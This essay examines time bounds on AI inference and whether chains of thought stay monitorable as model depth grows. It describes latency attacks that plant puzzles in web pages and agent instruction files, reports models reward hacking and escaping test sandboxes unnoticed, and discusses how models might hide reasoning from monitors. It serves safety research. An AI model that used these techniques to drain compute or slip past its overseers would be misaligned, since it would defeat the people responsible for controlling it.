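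Even a small share of late steps affects most long answers. If 1% of steps are late, independently of one another, the chance that a 300-token answer includes at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. In the deployment that Datta and colleagues studied, processing prompts on separate chips did not prevent late steps: every step that admitted new requests took 170 to 185 milliseconds, however many it admitted.

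Their own scheduler sets a margin in each step based on the slowest of its recent steps. For one model, the margin grew from 2.3 to about 50 milliseconds, a third of the time allowed. The share of late steps fell to 0.02% or less. At 0.02%, about 6% of 300-token answers would contain a late token if the delays were independent. Because the margin is predicted from recent traffic, it can also be too small when the traffic changes or the host stalls in a new way.

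### From a token cap to a time limit

Once a request starts running, the time T to answer it satisfies

T ≤ P + M × t

where P is the longest time to process the prompt, M the maximum number of tokens the model may generate and t the longest time for one token. The value of t has to hold at the longest permitted context, since attention costs more as the text grows. Any time the request spends in a queue comes on top.

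*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) reports how many tokens reasoning models use on several sets of questions. GPT-5 used about 600 tokens per answer, nearly all for reasoning, on factual questions that it answered using retrieved web pages. Suppose a service caps responses at 25,000 tokens, the amount OpenAI suggests reserving at first. Suppose also that generating a token usually takes 30 milliseconds, and that processing the prompt usually takes one second and never more than two.

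| Case | Tokens | Time per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | 600 | 30 ms | 19 seconds |
| Bound, if no step exceeds 150 ms | 25,000 | 150 ms | 63 minutes |
| Bound, if a step can take a second | 25,000 | 1 s | 7 hours |

The 63-minute bound is about 200 times the typical time. Most of the gap comes from the token cap, which is 42 times the usual length, and the rest from the fivefold allowance for slow steps. The last row is plausible, because Datta and colleagues saw pauses of up to a second under some schedulers. Neither value of t is a proven maximum, so the bounds are only as reliable as the measurements behind them.

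Airbus could accept a bound about 25% above some of its measured times. But a scheduler that reserved an hour for a 19-second answer would leave the hardware idle for more than 99% of that hour.

Models sometimes come near the token limit. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary language models of the same size. The reasoning models took much longer on hard problem sets than on easy ones, while the ordinary models took similar times on both. In each batch, a few slow requests kept running after the rest had finished, until they completed their reasoning or hit the token limit.

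### The driving coach

The bound is much more useful when the model's answer is very short. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) puts a language model in a simulated car, where it watches a learner approach a stop sign, slow down for a new speed limit or change lanes. Every 100 milliseconds, the program prompts the model to choose, in one line of at most 30 tokens, whether to do nothing, warn the driver or operate the car's controls.

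The researchers ran each of three Llama 3 models 300 times per scenario on a workstation and took the longest time they saw as that model's deadline:

- 186 milliseconds for the model with 1 billion parameters
- 250 milliseconds for 8 billion
- 613 milliseconds for 70 billion, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels about 6 metres

If the deadline passes without an answer, the program calls a deadline handler. This is ordinary code with fixed rules for a safe response, such as emergency braking or pulling over.

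Each deadline was derived from the model it applied to, but some answers in the simulation were still late. Prahlad and colleagues describe these misses as relatively rare, with more in the lane-change scenario than in the other two. They attribute the misses to three causes: the surrounding program also used processor time, the frequent calls to the model interfered with each other, and the model took longer when the driver's behaviour and the car's speed were changing quickly. The 300 test runs had not reproduced these conditions.

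The deadlines would have been too short even if they had. If 301 runs are independent and happen under identical conditions, each is equally likely to be the slowest, so the chance that the next run takes longer than all of the previous 300 is 1 in 301. At ten calls a second, that is about one late answer every 30 seconds. Even if 1% of all runs exceeded some time limit, 300 tests would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

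The handler therefore makes the car respond on time, even if the deadline is a poor estimate of the model's worst-case running time. To guarantee this, engineers would still have to bound the running times of the handler and the fallback, but static analysis can do that because both are short conventional programs. If the model is late, the driver then loses its advice and the car may stop unnecessarily.

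The smallest model was fast and had the shortest deadline, but its instructions were so poor that the car failed to stop at the sign.

### Networks that learn when to stop

In some networks the computation within a single pass also varies. The simplest such design, early exit, adds small classifiers at several depths, each of which produces an answer and a confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. The longest run uses every layer and every classifier, so a bound exists, though it is slightly higher than for the same network without exits. *A Panda?* (2020) observes that the design saves no computation on a worst-case input.

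Other designs repeat the same layers until a learned signal tells them to stop, and these have no such natural limit. Adaptive Computation Time, which Alex Graves introduced in 2016, works as follows:

1. After each repetition, a small part of the network outputs a halting value between 0 and 1.
2. The program adds this value to the sum of the earlier ones.
3. When the sum reaches a threshold just below 1, say 0.99, the repetitions stop.
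4. The result is a weighted average of the states after each repetition. The weights are the halting values, except that the last one is whatever remains to make the total exactly 1.

With halting values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35, the sum reaches 0.99 at the fourth repetition, and the weights are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. During training, a penalty on the number of repetitions teaches the network to stop early when it can. But the halting values can be arbitrarily small. If an unusual input produced a value of 0.001 every time, the network would run 990 repetitions.

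PonderNet, published by Banino and colleagues in 2021, treats stopping as a matter of chance. At repetition n the network outputs a probability λₙ of stopping there, given that it has not stopped already. The probability that it stops at exactly that point is

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

Training minimises the average error over all possible stopping points and keeps their distribution close to one the designer chose. If the probability λ of stopping after each repetition is always 0.2, the network runs five repetitions on average but has a 0.5% chance of running more than 24. This chance shrinks with every further repetition but never reaches zero.

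In both cases, training affects how many repetitions are likely but doesn't set a maximum, so the usual solution is a counter that forces a stop after K repetitions. If each repetition takes at most time t, the repeated part takes at most K × t, regardless of the halting signal. For the PonderNet example with K = 24, the bound is about five times the average, far better than the factor of 200 for the language model. If an input would have needed more than K repetitions, the network has to answer before it has finished computing.

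### A certificate for the controller

Some researchers have tried to certify the part of the network that decides when to stop. In *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) built a controller that behaves like a set of connected springs with friction. Signals from the network, such as its progress and uncertainty, push on the springs, and the springs' positions adjust the threshold for stopping.

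The certificate concerns the stability of the springs, meaning that a disturbance dies away if nothing else pushes on them. The researchers can check this for a trained controller by calculating the spectral radius of its update rule, which must be below 1. They state that this covers only the controller, not the loop it forms with the network it controls.

The certificate does not bound the number of repetitions the network will run. The controller could settle into a state in which the halting signal never reaches the stopping threshold. In the experiments, the running time is bounded because the program allows at most 24 repetitions, and the same cap would work with an unstable controller. Deriving a bound from the controller itself would require a proof that the halting signal always crosses the threshold within a certain number of steps. Such a proof would limit the repetitions in the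 same way as the loop counter that tools such as Bound-T look for.

The experiments also give little reason to prefer this controller for other purposes. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues trained small transformers of about 5 million parameters to track successive rearrangements of five objects, then tested whether the networks ran more repetitions on sequences longer than any in training. On one version of the task, the correlation between sequence length and repetitions was 0.172 with the spring controller and 0.167 with an ordinary learned controller, a difference well within the noise. On the other version, the learned controller did slightly better, at 0.277 against 0.242. The type of spring dynamics made no difference to accuracy. The researchers conclude that their controller's advantage is its stability proof, not better performance.

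### When someone looks for the worst case

An attacker searches for the slow paths that ordinary tests miss. Gu and colleagues call these latency attacks and explain that, unlike the usual flood of traffic against a website, they can cause a great deal of computation with a single normal-looking request. The answer often stays correct, so a monitor that checks only answers will not detect the attack. Most of these attacks find slow inputs without showing that they are the slowest possible, so they give only a lower bound on the worst-case running time, as the longest time observed in testing does.

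Sponge examples are an early form of attack in which the attacker searches for inputs that make a network do as much work as possible while it still gives the same classification. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the original experiments raised energy use and delay about 30-fold in some language-processing models. A single input to a commercial translation service took several seconds instead of about a millisecond. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and some of these attacks exploit this with inputs that leave few zeros to skip.

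An attacker can target early exits by making small changes to an image that keep the classifiers' confidence low, so the network keeps running. The attack can at most make the network run to the end, so one that normally stops a third of the way through can become about three times slower. Gu and colleagues note that the amount of computation can approach or exceed that of an ordinary network without exits, in which case the early exits no longer save any computation.

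Reasoning models leave more room for attacks that increase running time. Kumar and colleagues hid unrelated puzzles in web pages and other material that a model reads while answering someone else's question. The model solved the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then usually answered the question as well as before. OpenAI's o1 used 13 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of factual questions as it did without the puzzles, and 46 times as many on another.

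The 46-fold increase is large mostly because o1 needed only 160 reasoning tokens on that set of questions without the attack. Under attack, it used between 7,150 and 7,710 on all five sets.

The attack also worked on coding agents. When Kumar and colleagues planted the puzzles in the agents' instruction files, the number of reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, and the resulting programs still passed all their tests. Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

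In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to attack others directly by writing short, natural-sounding questions that provoke very long reasoning. These questions led to an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens across the reasoning models they tested. Filters on the question and the beginning of the answer together caught only 1.6% of the questions.

A token cap does not stop an attacker from making each token require more computation. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens. The large model then checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first disagreement. In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) added text to documents that made the two models disagree more often. In the strongest case, the large model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token, and some attacks made the service slower than it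 would have been without drafts. The attack works even on answers that have already reached the token cap. It is harder to carry out because the attacker needs access to the large model's internals, but the added text also partly works on other models.

Each pass still yields at least one token, so P + M × t is still a valid bound if t is the time for one full pass plus the time wasted on the draft. Calculating t from the usual speed with drafts would make the bound too low.

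### What a cap does to an attack

Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handles one request at a time. Most requests were short factual questions, and 10% were attacks.

| Cap on response (tokens) | Share of computing time used by attacks | Fall in ordinary requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27% | 29% |
| 8,000 | 43% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 57% | 45% |
| 32,000 | 64% | 50% |

These shares imply that an attack took about 3 times as long as an ordinary request under the lowest cap and 16 times as long under the highest. The cap limits the damage per request whether or not the attack is recognised. However, the ordinary questions in the simulation were easy. On a server with many hard questions, the attacks would stand out less, and low caps would cut off more legitimate answers. Liu and colleagues say that providers often choose caps of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for this reason.

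The figures for o1 show why a cap is hard to set. A cap of 25,000 tokens would not have stopped o1 from solving the hidden puzzles, which took fewer than 8,000. A cap of 1,000 reasoning tokens would have reduced the worst increase from 46-fold to about 6-fold. But o1 normally used 1,300 on a set of murder mysteries, so it would have left many of them unanswered even without an attack.

The effect of a cap also depends on where it applies. Gu and colleagues distinguish between limits on the work that enters an expensive stage and limits on the results that leave it. A detector that reports at most 100 objects may still have compared 10,000 boxes to find them. Similarly, limiting the visible length of an answer does not limit hidden reasoning.

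Other defences try to remove the attack before the cap is needed. Three commercial and open-source filters for malicious prompts caught none of the hidden puzzles Kumar and colleagues tried, presumably because a puzzle is not harmful in itself. Using another model to strip irrelevant text from the web page removed puzzles written to suit the page, but roughly halved the accuracy of the answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the amount of reasoning on the user's question alone, which the attacker cannot edit.

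Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, had a second model read the reasoning as it was generated and interrupt it when it began to loop or wander. The monitor let about 98% of sound reasoning continue and kept the tokens wasted under attack to at most 0.29 times the normal amount. It can miss an attack, so it does not bound the running time by itself, and it needs access to the reasoning text.

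When a response hits the cap, the server has used a known maximum amount of compute, and the user gets a truncated answer or none. A server can also refuse a request at the start if it has no room for the maximum. Either way, the attacker can't make the server use unlimited compute but may still deny someone an answer. How much that matters depends on the fallback, which Gu and colleagues list among the factors that determine whether a slow model leads to a system failure. A chatbot user can ask again, but if a car's fallback is emergency braking, anyone who can slow down the model can make the car brake.

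## What does a fixed amount of computation per token rule out?

A language model processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, which helps engineers bound the time per token. This design may also make the model easier to oversee, because reasoning too long for one forward pass has to go through text.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, bases this argument on how information moves through a transformer. Each layer updates the network's internal state for a token, using what the layer below computed for that token and for earlier ones. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward through the text, but it can return from a late layer to an early one only if the top layer produces a token, which the bottom layer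 reads in the next pass.

Suppose a task consists of 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one and takes a whole layer. A model with 100 layers can do at most 100 of these steps in one pass, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least nine times to finish.

Writing harmless text in the meantime doesn't avoid this limit. A model that writes 10,000 tokens about the weather makes 10,000 passes, and later passes can look up internal results from earlier ones. The extra passes let the model do more work in parallel, but each look-up also moves up a layer, so the longest hidden chain is still only 100 layers long.

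Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The architecture supports only the first claim. The second depends on training, because it is by predicting human text that models learn to use words roughly as people do. The architecture doesn't prevent a model from giving words private meanings or writing out only the innocent part of its reasoning.

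Models also write down a lot of reasoning that they could have done silently. For example, some wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks. A monitor (usually a second model that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious) can catch this, but Korbak and colleagues warn that the habit may not last, for instance if developers penalise long chains of thought. A compute bound removes the monitor's dependence on this habit only for tasks that the model cannot do without writing.

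### Circuit depth

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives the idea of a long chain a precise meaning. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, called gates, connected by wires without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If each gate adds two numbers, adding eight numbers takes seven gates but has a depth of three, because four pairs can be added at once, then two, then one. Depth is therefore roughly the time a calculation would take with unlimited processors.

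Some tasks can be done in far fewer sequential steps than they seem to need. Arrabal-Campos and colleagues tested their networks on tracking five objects through successive rearrangements. Following 1,000 rearrangements one at a time takes 1,000 steps. But any two successive rearrangements combine into a single one, so a circuit that keeps combining them in pairs needs only ten rounds. Other tasks seem to have no such shortcut. If a program scrambles a number 1,000 times, each scramble needs the output of the last, and for a well-designed scrambling function nobody knows how to get the final number without doing the scrambles in order.

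Theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it has to answer in one pass. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and test whether enough of them are 1. Constant depth means that the depth stays the same however long the input is, and polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. The transformer stays within this class because each layer consists of sums, products and similar operations that threshold circuits can do in constant depth, and a fixed number of such layers keeps the total depth constant.

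*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarises this line of work as giving a depth of O(1) (constant) or O(log n), depending on the assumptions. Writing out steps lifts the restriction because each new token gives the network another pass that starts from the last result. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that a chain of thought makes a transformer strictly more powerful.

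These theorems are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can infer very little from them about a particular model. Theorists believe that the five-object task lies outside TC⁰, so a transformer of fixed depth should fail at it once the sequence is long enough. But a 30-layer network that combined rearrangements in pairs, one round per layer, could follow 2³⁰ of them, about a billion, which is far more than would fit in its context. Training might not produce this pairwise method, but the theorem gives no reason to expect failure at any length a user would try.

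The more worrying cases also depend on unproved conjectures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. A computer can solve this problem in polynomial time, but if widely believed conjectures hold, no circuit of depth O(log n) can solve it. They think this suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

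The reliance on plausible but unproven conjectures is probably the smaller weakness of these results. The larger one is that the results concern circuits that solve every instance of a problem exactly, while a model with a harmful aim needs only a good enough plan for its situation. The model may also have learned most of that plan from its training text.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the argument into a number that anyone can calculate for a particular model. They start with the depth of a network that computes a function f:

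Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits of polynomial size that compute f, of the circuit's longest path

Here "polynomial" means polynomial in the number of parameters in the network. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or it may apply a piecewise smooth function to a single number. Because the definition considers every circuit that computes f, the result doesn't depend on what an engineer chooses to call a layer. The size limit excludes a giant lookup table of the correct output for every possible input. Such a table could be shallow, but its depth wouldn't show how much reasoning the original network did.

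The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can interpret, such as the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between any marked point and the marked points that feed into it. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning may do a long serial computation in total, but its opaque serial depth is that of one forward pass.

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of the obvious circuit instead, which gives an upper bound. Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

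- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and replaces a negative result with zero (depth 1). This adds 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights at the same time (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and again replaces a negative result with zero (1). This adds 4.
- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2). This adds 3.

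The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network does 24 multiplications, one for each weight, but only three of them lie on the longest path.

The same method gives these bounds for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with published weights. T is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Bound on depth | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 |
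| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Context length contributes just 340 of the largest model's 11,662 steps.

The tightness of the bound depends on the analyst's effort, as it does for worst-case execution times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published an automatic calculator that takes a few seconds and gives results about 28% higher than their calculations by hand. They also ran it on a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the weights. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for this design, which had 11 billion active parameters and 28 layers, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Spreading parameters across experts evidently adds capacity without adding much depth.

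Setting the bound too high is a harmless error here. The problem is that the bound is measured in gates along a path, and nobody knows how many gates correspond to one step of reasoning. A path of thousands of gates therefore does not imply thousands of reasoning steps.

### How depth grows in other designs

The measure is most useful for comparing architectures. In the table below, L is the number of layers, D the width of the network, T the number of tokens and K the number of hidden "thoughts". The last column gives a rough example for L = 100, D = 10,000, T = 100,000 and K = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

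| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Compared with a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L · (log T + log D) | 1 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D | about 450 |
| Latent chain of thought | K · L · (log T + log D) | 10,000 |
| Opaque memory kept between requests | No bound from L, T and D | Unlimited |

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so a chain of dependent computations can run the whole length of the text. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer without choosing a token, so each thought adds the depth of a full pass. The depth figure is based on the assumption that people can't read these states, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether some could be translated into words.

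Opaque memory is the extreme case. If a model can store internal states, read them back, process them further and store the result, an item in memory may be the product of any amount of hidden computation. Memory made of ordinary text does not add to the depth.

The way a system usually runs can make its serial depth look greater than it is. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally passes a hidden state from token to token. But Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a mathematically equivalent calculation handles the tokens in parallel, with only a logarithmic increase in depth. Mamba's depth is therefore only moderately higher than that of a comparable transformer. Looped models multiply their depth by the number of loops.

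### What should count as readable?

All of these figures depend on which points someone marks as interpretable, a term that Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit has no precise definition. They suggest either testing whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from those points, or asking what training optimised them to do.

Sheffield and colleagues, writing from the safety research group Redwood Research, developed the second idea into a more specific, though fairly permissive, rule. They call the resulting measure NLS depth, for depth separated by "natural-language-rooted" points. A point qualifies under these conditions:

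- The model learned to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images, in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.
- Its possible outputs are still the tokens it learned then. This excludes internal states, invented symbols and blends of several words.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat those tokens as some other type of data.
- Training does not send gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change, backwards through the tokens.

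Sheffield and colleagues think the last condition mostly follows from the others. They state it anyway because such training could easily push tokens towards meanings that no person would recognise.

The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could train one network to encode a model's internal state as a long passage of English and another to decode it, then pass the English from one step to the next. Every step would read and write text, but the text would be only an encoding of the hidden state.

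For a standard transformer, the NLS depth is approximately

L · (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

With 100 layers, a width of 10,000 and a context of 100,000 tokens, this comes to 100 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 9,000. A context ten times as long raises it to 9,300. The definition allows more powerful gates than the one by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. Sheffield and colleagues get a bound of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490, partly because of these more powerful gates and partly through closer optimisation. Bounds for two models are therefore comparable only if they use the same counting rules.

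A company can work out a planned model's NLS depth from its architecture, training recipe and intended configuration before paying for the training run. It can't test how readable the model's reasoning is until the model exists.

However, the measure misses much of what happens in later training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, may turn its chain of thought into near-gibberish. A penalty on length may remove the informative parts, and a developer can train a model to do several steps in one pass that it used to write out. None of this changes the NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues designed the measure this way because they wanted to separate today's designs from much deeper ones without arguing about how much training makes text unreadable.

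The measure can also give a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has two normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each procedure adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. But each procedure works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

NLS depth also doesn't reflect how many models work together. If models with deep hidden reasoning began exchanging internal states instead of text, the NLS depth might barely change while the amount of unreadable computation grew enormously. To measure that computation, Sheffield and colleagues propose separately counting the total operations in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

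### How fast depth is growing

Among open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that NLS depth grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, N. A well-known rule for efficient training has N grow as the square root of the training computation, C. Depth should then grow as

(C^(1/2))^(1/4) = C^(1/8)

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Taking the eighth root gives 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22, or 22% more depth a year, which doubles depth every three to four years. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one exceeded twice that. Developers have instead lengthened the written reasoning.

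The estimate assumes companies keep building the same kind of model. Switching to a latent chain of thought with 1,000 steps would multiply the depth by 1,000 at once.

### What models can do without writing

Depth is growing slowly, but models' ability to solve hard problems silently seems to be growing quickly, which suggests that depth does not determine it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

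Both times estimate difficulty and don't measure serial steps. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because the right approach is hard to spot, while a model that recognises the approach may need only a short calculation. Still, depth alone can't easily explain a nearly sevenfold increase. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, so architecture may have contributed.

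Another influence is the quality of pretraining. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the pretrained model has a lower perplexity, which is a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes of architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer draganover collected evidence for the same link and concluded that lower perplexity consistently comes with more ability to work without a chain of thought.

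This is a problem for the depth argument, because pretraining directly aims to lower perplexity. A plausible explanation is that a better-trained network gets more done in each step. Someone who knows that 17 × 17 is 289 can use the result at once, while someone who doesn't has to work it out, even if both can hold the same number of steps in mind.

It is also difficult to measure what a model can do without a chain of thought. A 2026 study by Gould and colleagues estimated the time horizons of models working in this way, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete. Sheffield and colleagues say it is unclear how far the models in that study fell short of their full ability when told to answer at once. Researchers can train a model on similar problems to bring out its full ability, but that training may teach it something new. A low score is therefore weaker reassurance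 than a low depth, because depth follows from the model's design.

Because depth has grown slowly while silent reasoning has improved quickly, the theorem still holds but is less useful. Depth limits the number of steps in a row, but an overseer wants to know how much reasoning fits into them. Like the cap on comparisons in Takano's scan matcher, a limit on depth can hold without limiting the quantity that matters. As models fit more reasoning into the same number of steps, fewer tasks force them to write out their reasoning. NLS depth is still a good warning of a radical change in architecture, which would raise it by a factor of hundreds or thousands. To find out what a particular model can do unseen, I would trust direct tests more, even though they are difficult.

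### When necessary text is still misleading

A model may need to write out reasoning to finish a task and still leave out the important part. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes several levels of necessity rather than a yes or no, and separates the things a monitor might want to know, such as the steps a model took and why it gave a certain answer. An agent that reviews a large program for security flaws might need pages of notes to understand the code, but hardly any to decide not to mention one flaw.

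Early tests were fairly encouraging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which language models needed a chain of thought to do well, and struggled to do so while evading a monitor. They add that a transformer can in theory hide undetectable messages in its text, and expect that training a model to do this would eventually work.

Rewording a model's reasoning is one way to look for hidden messages in it. If the model performs equally well after another system has reworded each step, it probably wasn't relying on a code in the original wording. Sheffield and colleagues report mixed evidence from such tests. Rewording can moderately reduce performance in models not trained for it, partly because it removes expressions of doubt. However, an experiment by Anthropic suggests that models can learn to handle some rewording.

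AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their chains of thought, and 凤凰网 reports that newer models managed this more often than older ones. They still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often they do this in ordinary use. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase models' control over what their chains of thought show. They consider this control and silent reasoning imperfect indicators, but expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

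AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from its pre-release testing. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Does serious harm take long reasoning?

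Even a perfect guarantee about long reasoning protects only against harms that require long reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think many of the worst harms do, including secretly running an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, behaving well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. They argue that a model can consider many strategies in parallel, but at some point it probably has to develop one and revise it as it finds problems.

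Korbak and colleagues also expect planning and avoiding detection to take extended reasoning, but they call it an open question whether the most serious harms generally require it. They note that some dangerous actions need very little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. An agent that already has permission to change a hospital's drug records can do great damage with one wrong entry. The depth argument is strongest when a model must overcome many obstacles to cause harm, and each permission an operator grants removes some of them.

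AISI's tests in simulated sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, give some indirect evidence. The researchers told models to try to escape while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Complicated actions need not involve deep reasoning, so this is not a direct test of the depth argument. But the escapes the monitor missed were mostly simpler ones, which are also the kind a model is most likely to plan without writing anything down.

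## What is lost when a model can vary its depth at each token?

A looped model uses the same weights several times for each token. Every loop lengthens the chain of calculation that nobody can read, which weakens the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text. How much it weakens depends on the number of loops and on what the model carries from one token to the next.

### How looping adds depth

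A looped model can repeat all of its layers or only some of them. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, define its effective depth as

L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

where L_fixed is the number of layers that run once, L_loop the number that repeat and T the number of loops.

| Model | Fixed layers | Looped layers | Loops | Effective depth |
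|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn, average in training | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Huginn, 64 loops | 4 | 4 | 64 | 260 |

Looping saves memory but not computation per token. Sebastian Raschka writes in *GPT-6 Astra, looped transformers, and hidden reasoning* (2026) that Nanbeige stores 22 layers but does about as much computation per token as a network with 44 different layers. The extra passes also make better use of the weights. Raschka cites a September 2026 study that compared looped and ordinary networks of about the same size and computation per token. It estimated that the looped networks needed 7 to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

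Some designs set the number of loops separately for each token. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design, a small trained router sends each token through the shared layers one, two or three times.

A maximum number of loops bounds both the depth and the running time of all these models, but the weights don't fix that maximum. Huginn's developers varied the number of loops during training, so whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64. Going from 8 to 64 raises the effective depth from 36 to 260 without adding parameters. A developer would have to add and train new layers to deepen an ordinary transformer that much.

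### Carrying hidden state from token to token

Looping normally leaves the limit on hidden chains in place, because attention in each loop uses only what the same loop produced for earlier tokens. Ouro-2.6B has no hidden chain longer than 192 layers, no matter how long its answer is.

A model that carries its internal state forward has no such limit. Raschka describes the full-bandwidth transformer, an August 2026 design that mixes the final internal state from one token into the input for the next. The model still writes a token at every step, but a calculation can continue in its internal state for the whole answer. Over 10,000 tokens, a model with 192 layers could carry out a hidden calculation 1.92 million layers long. On mathematics problems, a base model with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning with this design and was at least as accurate. The shortening disappeared after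 the developers trained the model to follow instructions.

A memory-saving shortcut can create the same problem in a looped model. Attention normally keeps a separate record for each loop. Suppose a model runs ten loops but has room for only five records, so loop 6 overwrites the record from loop 1. The next token can then read, in its first loop, a result that took five loops to compute, add five more loops of work, and pass that on. After 1,000 tokens the hidden chain is about 5,000 loops long, although no token went through more than ten. Huginn has an option like this. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing records between loops, but the model performed worse, so they kept the records separate. To bound hidden depth, an assessor therefore has to check what each loop can read as well as how many loops there are.

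### The Ouro experiment

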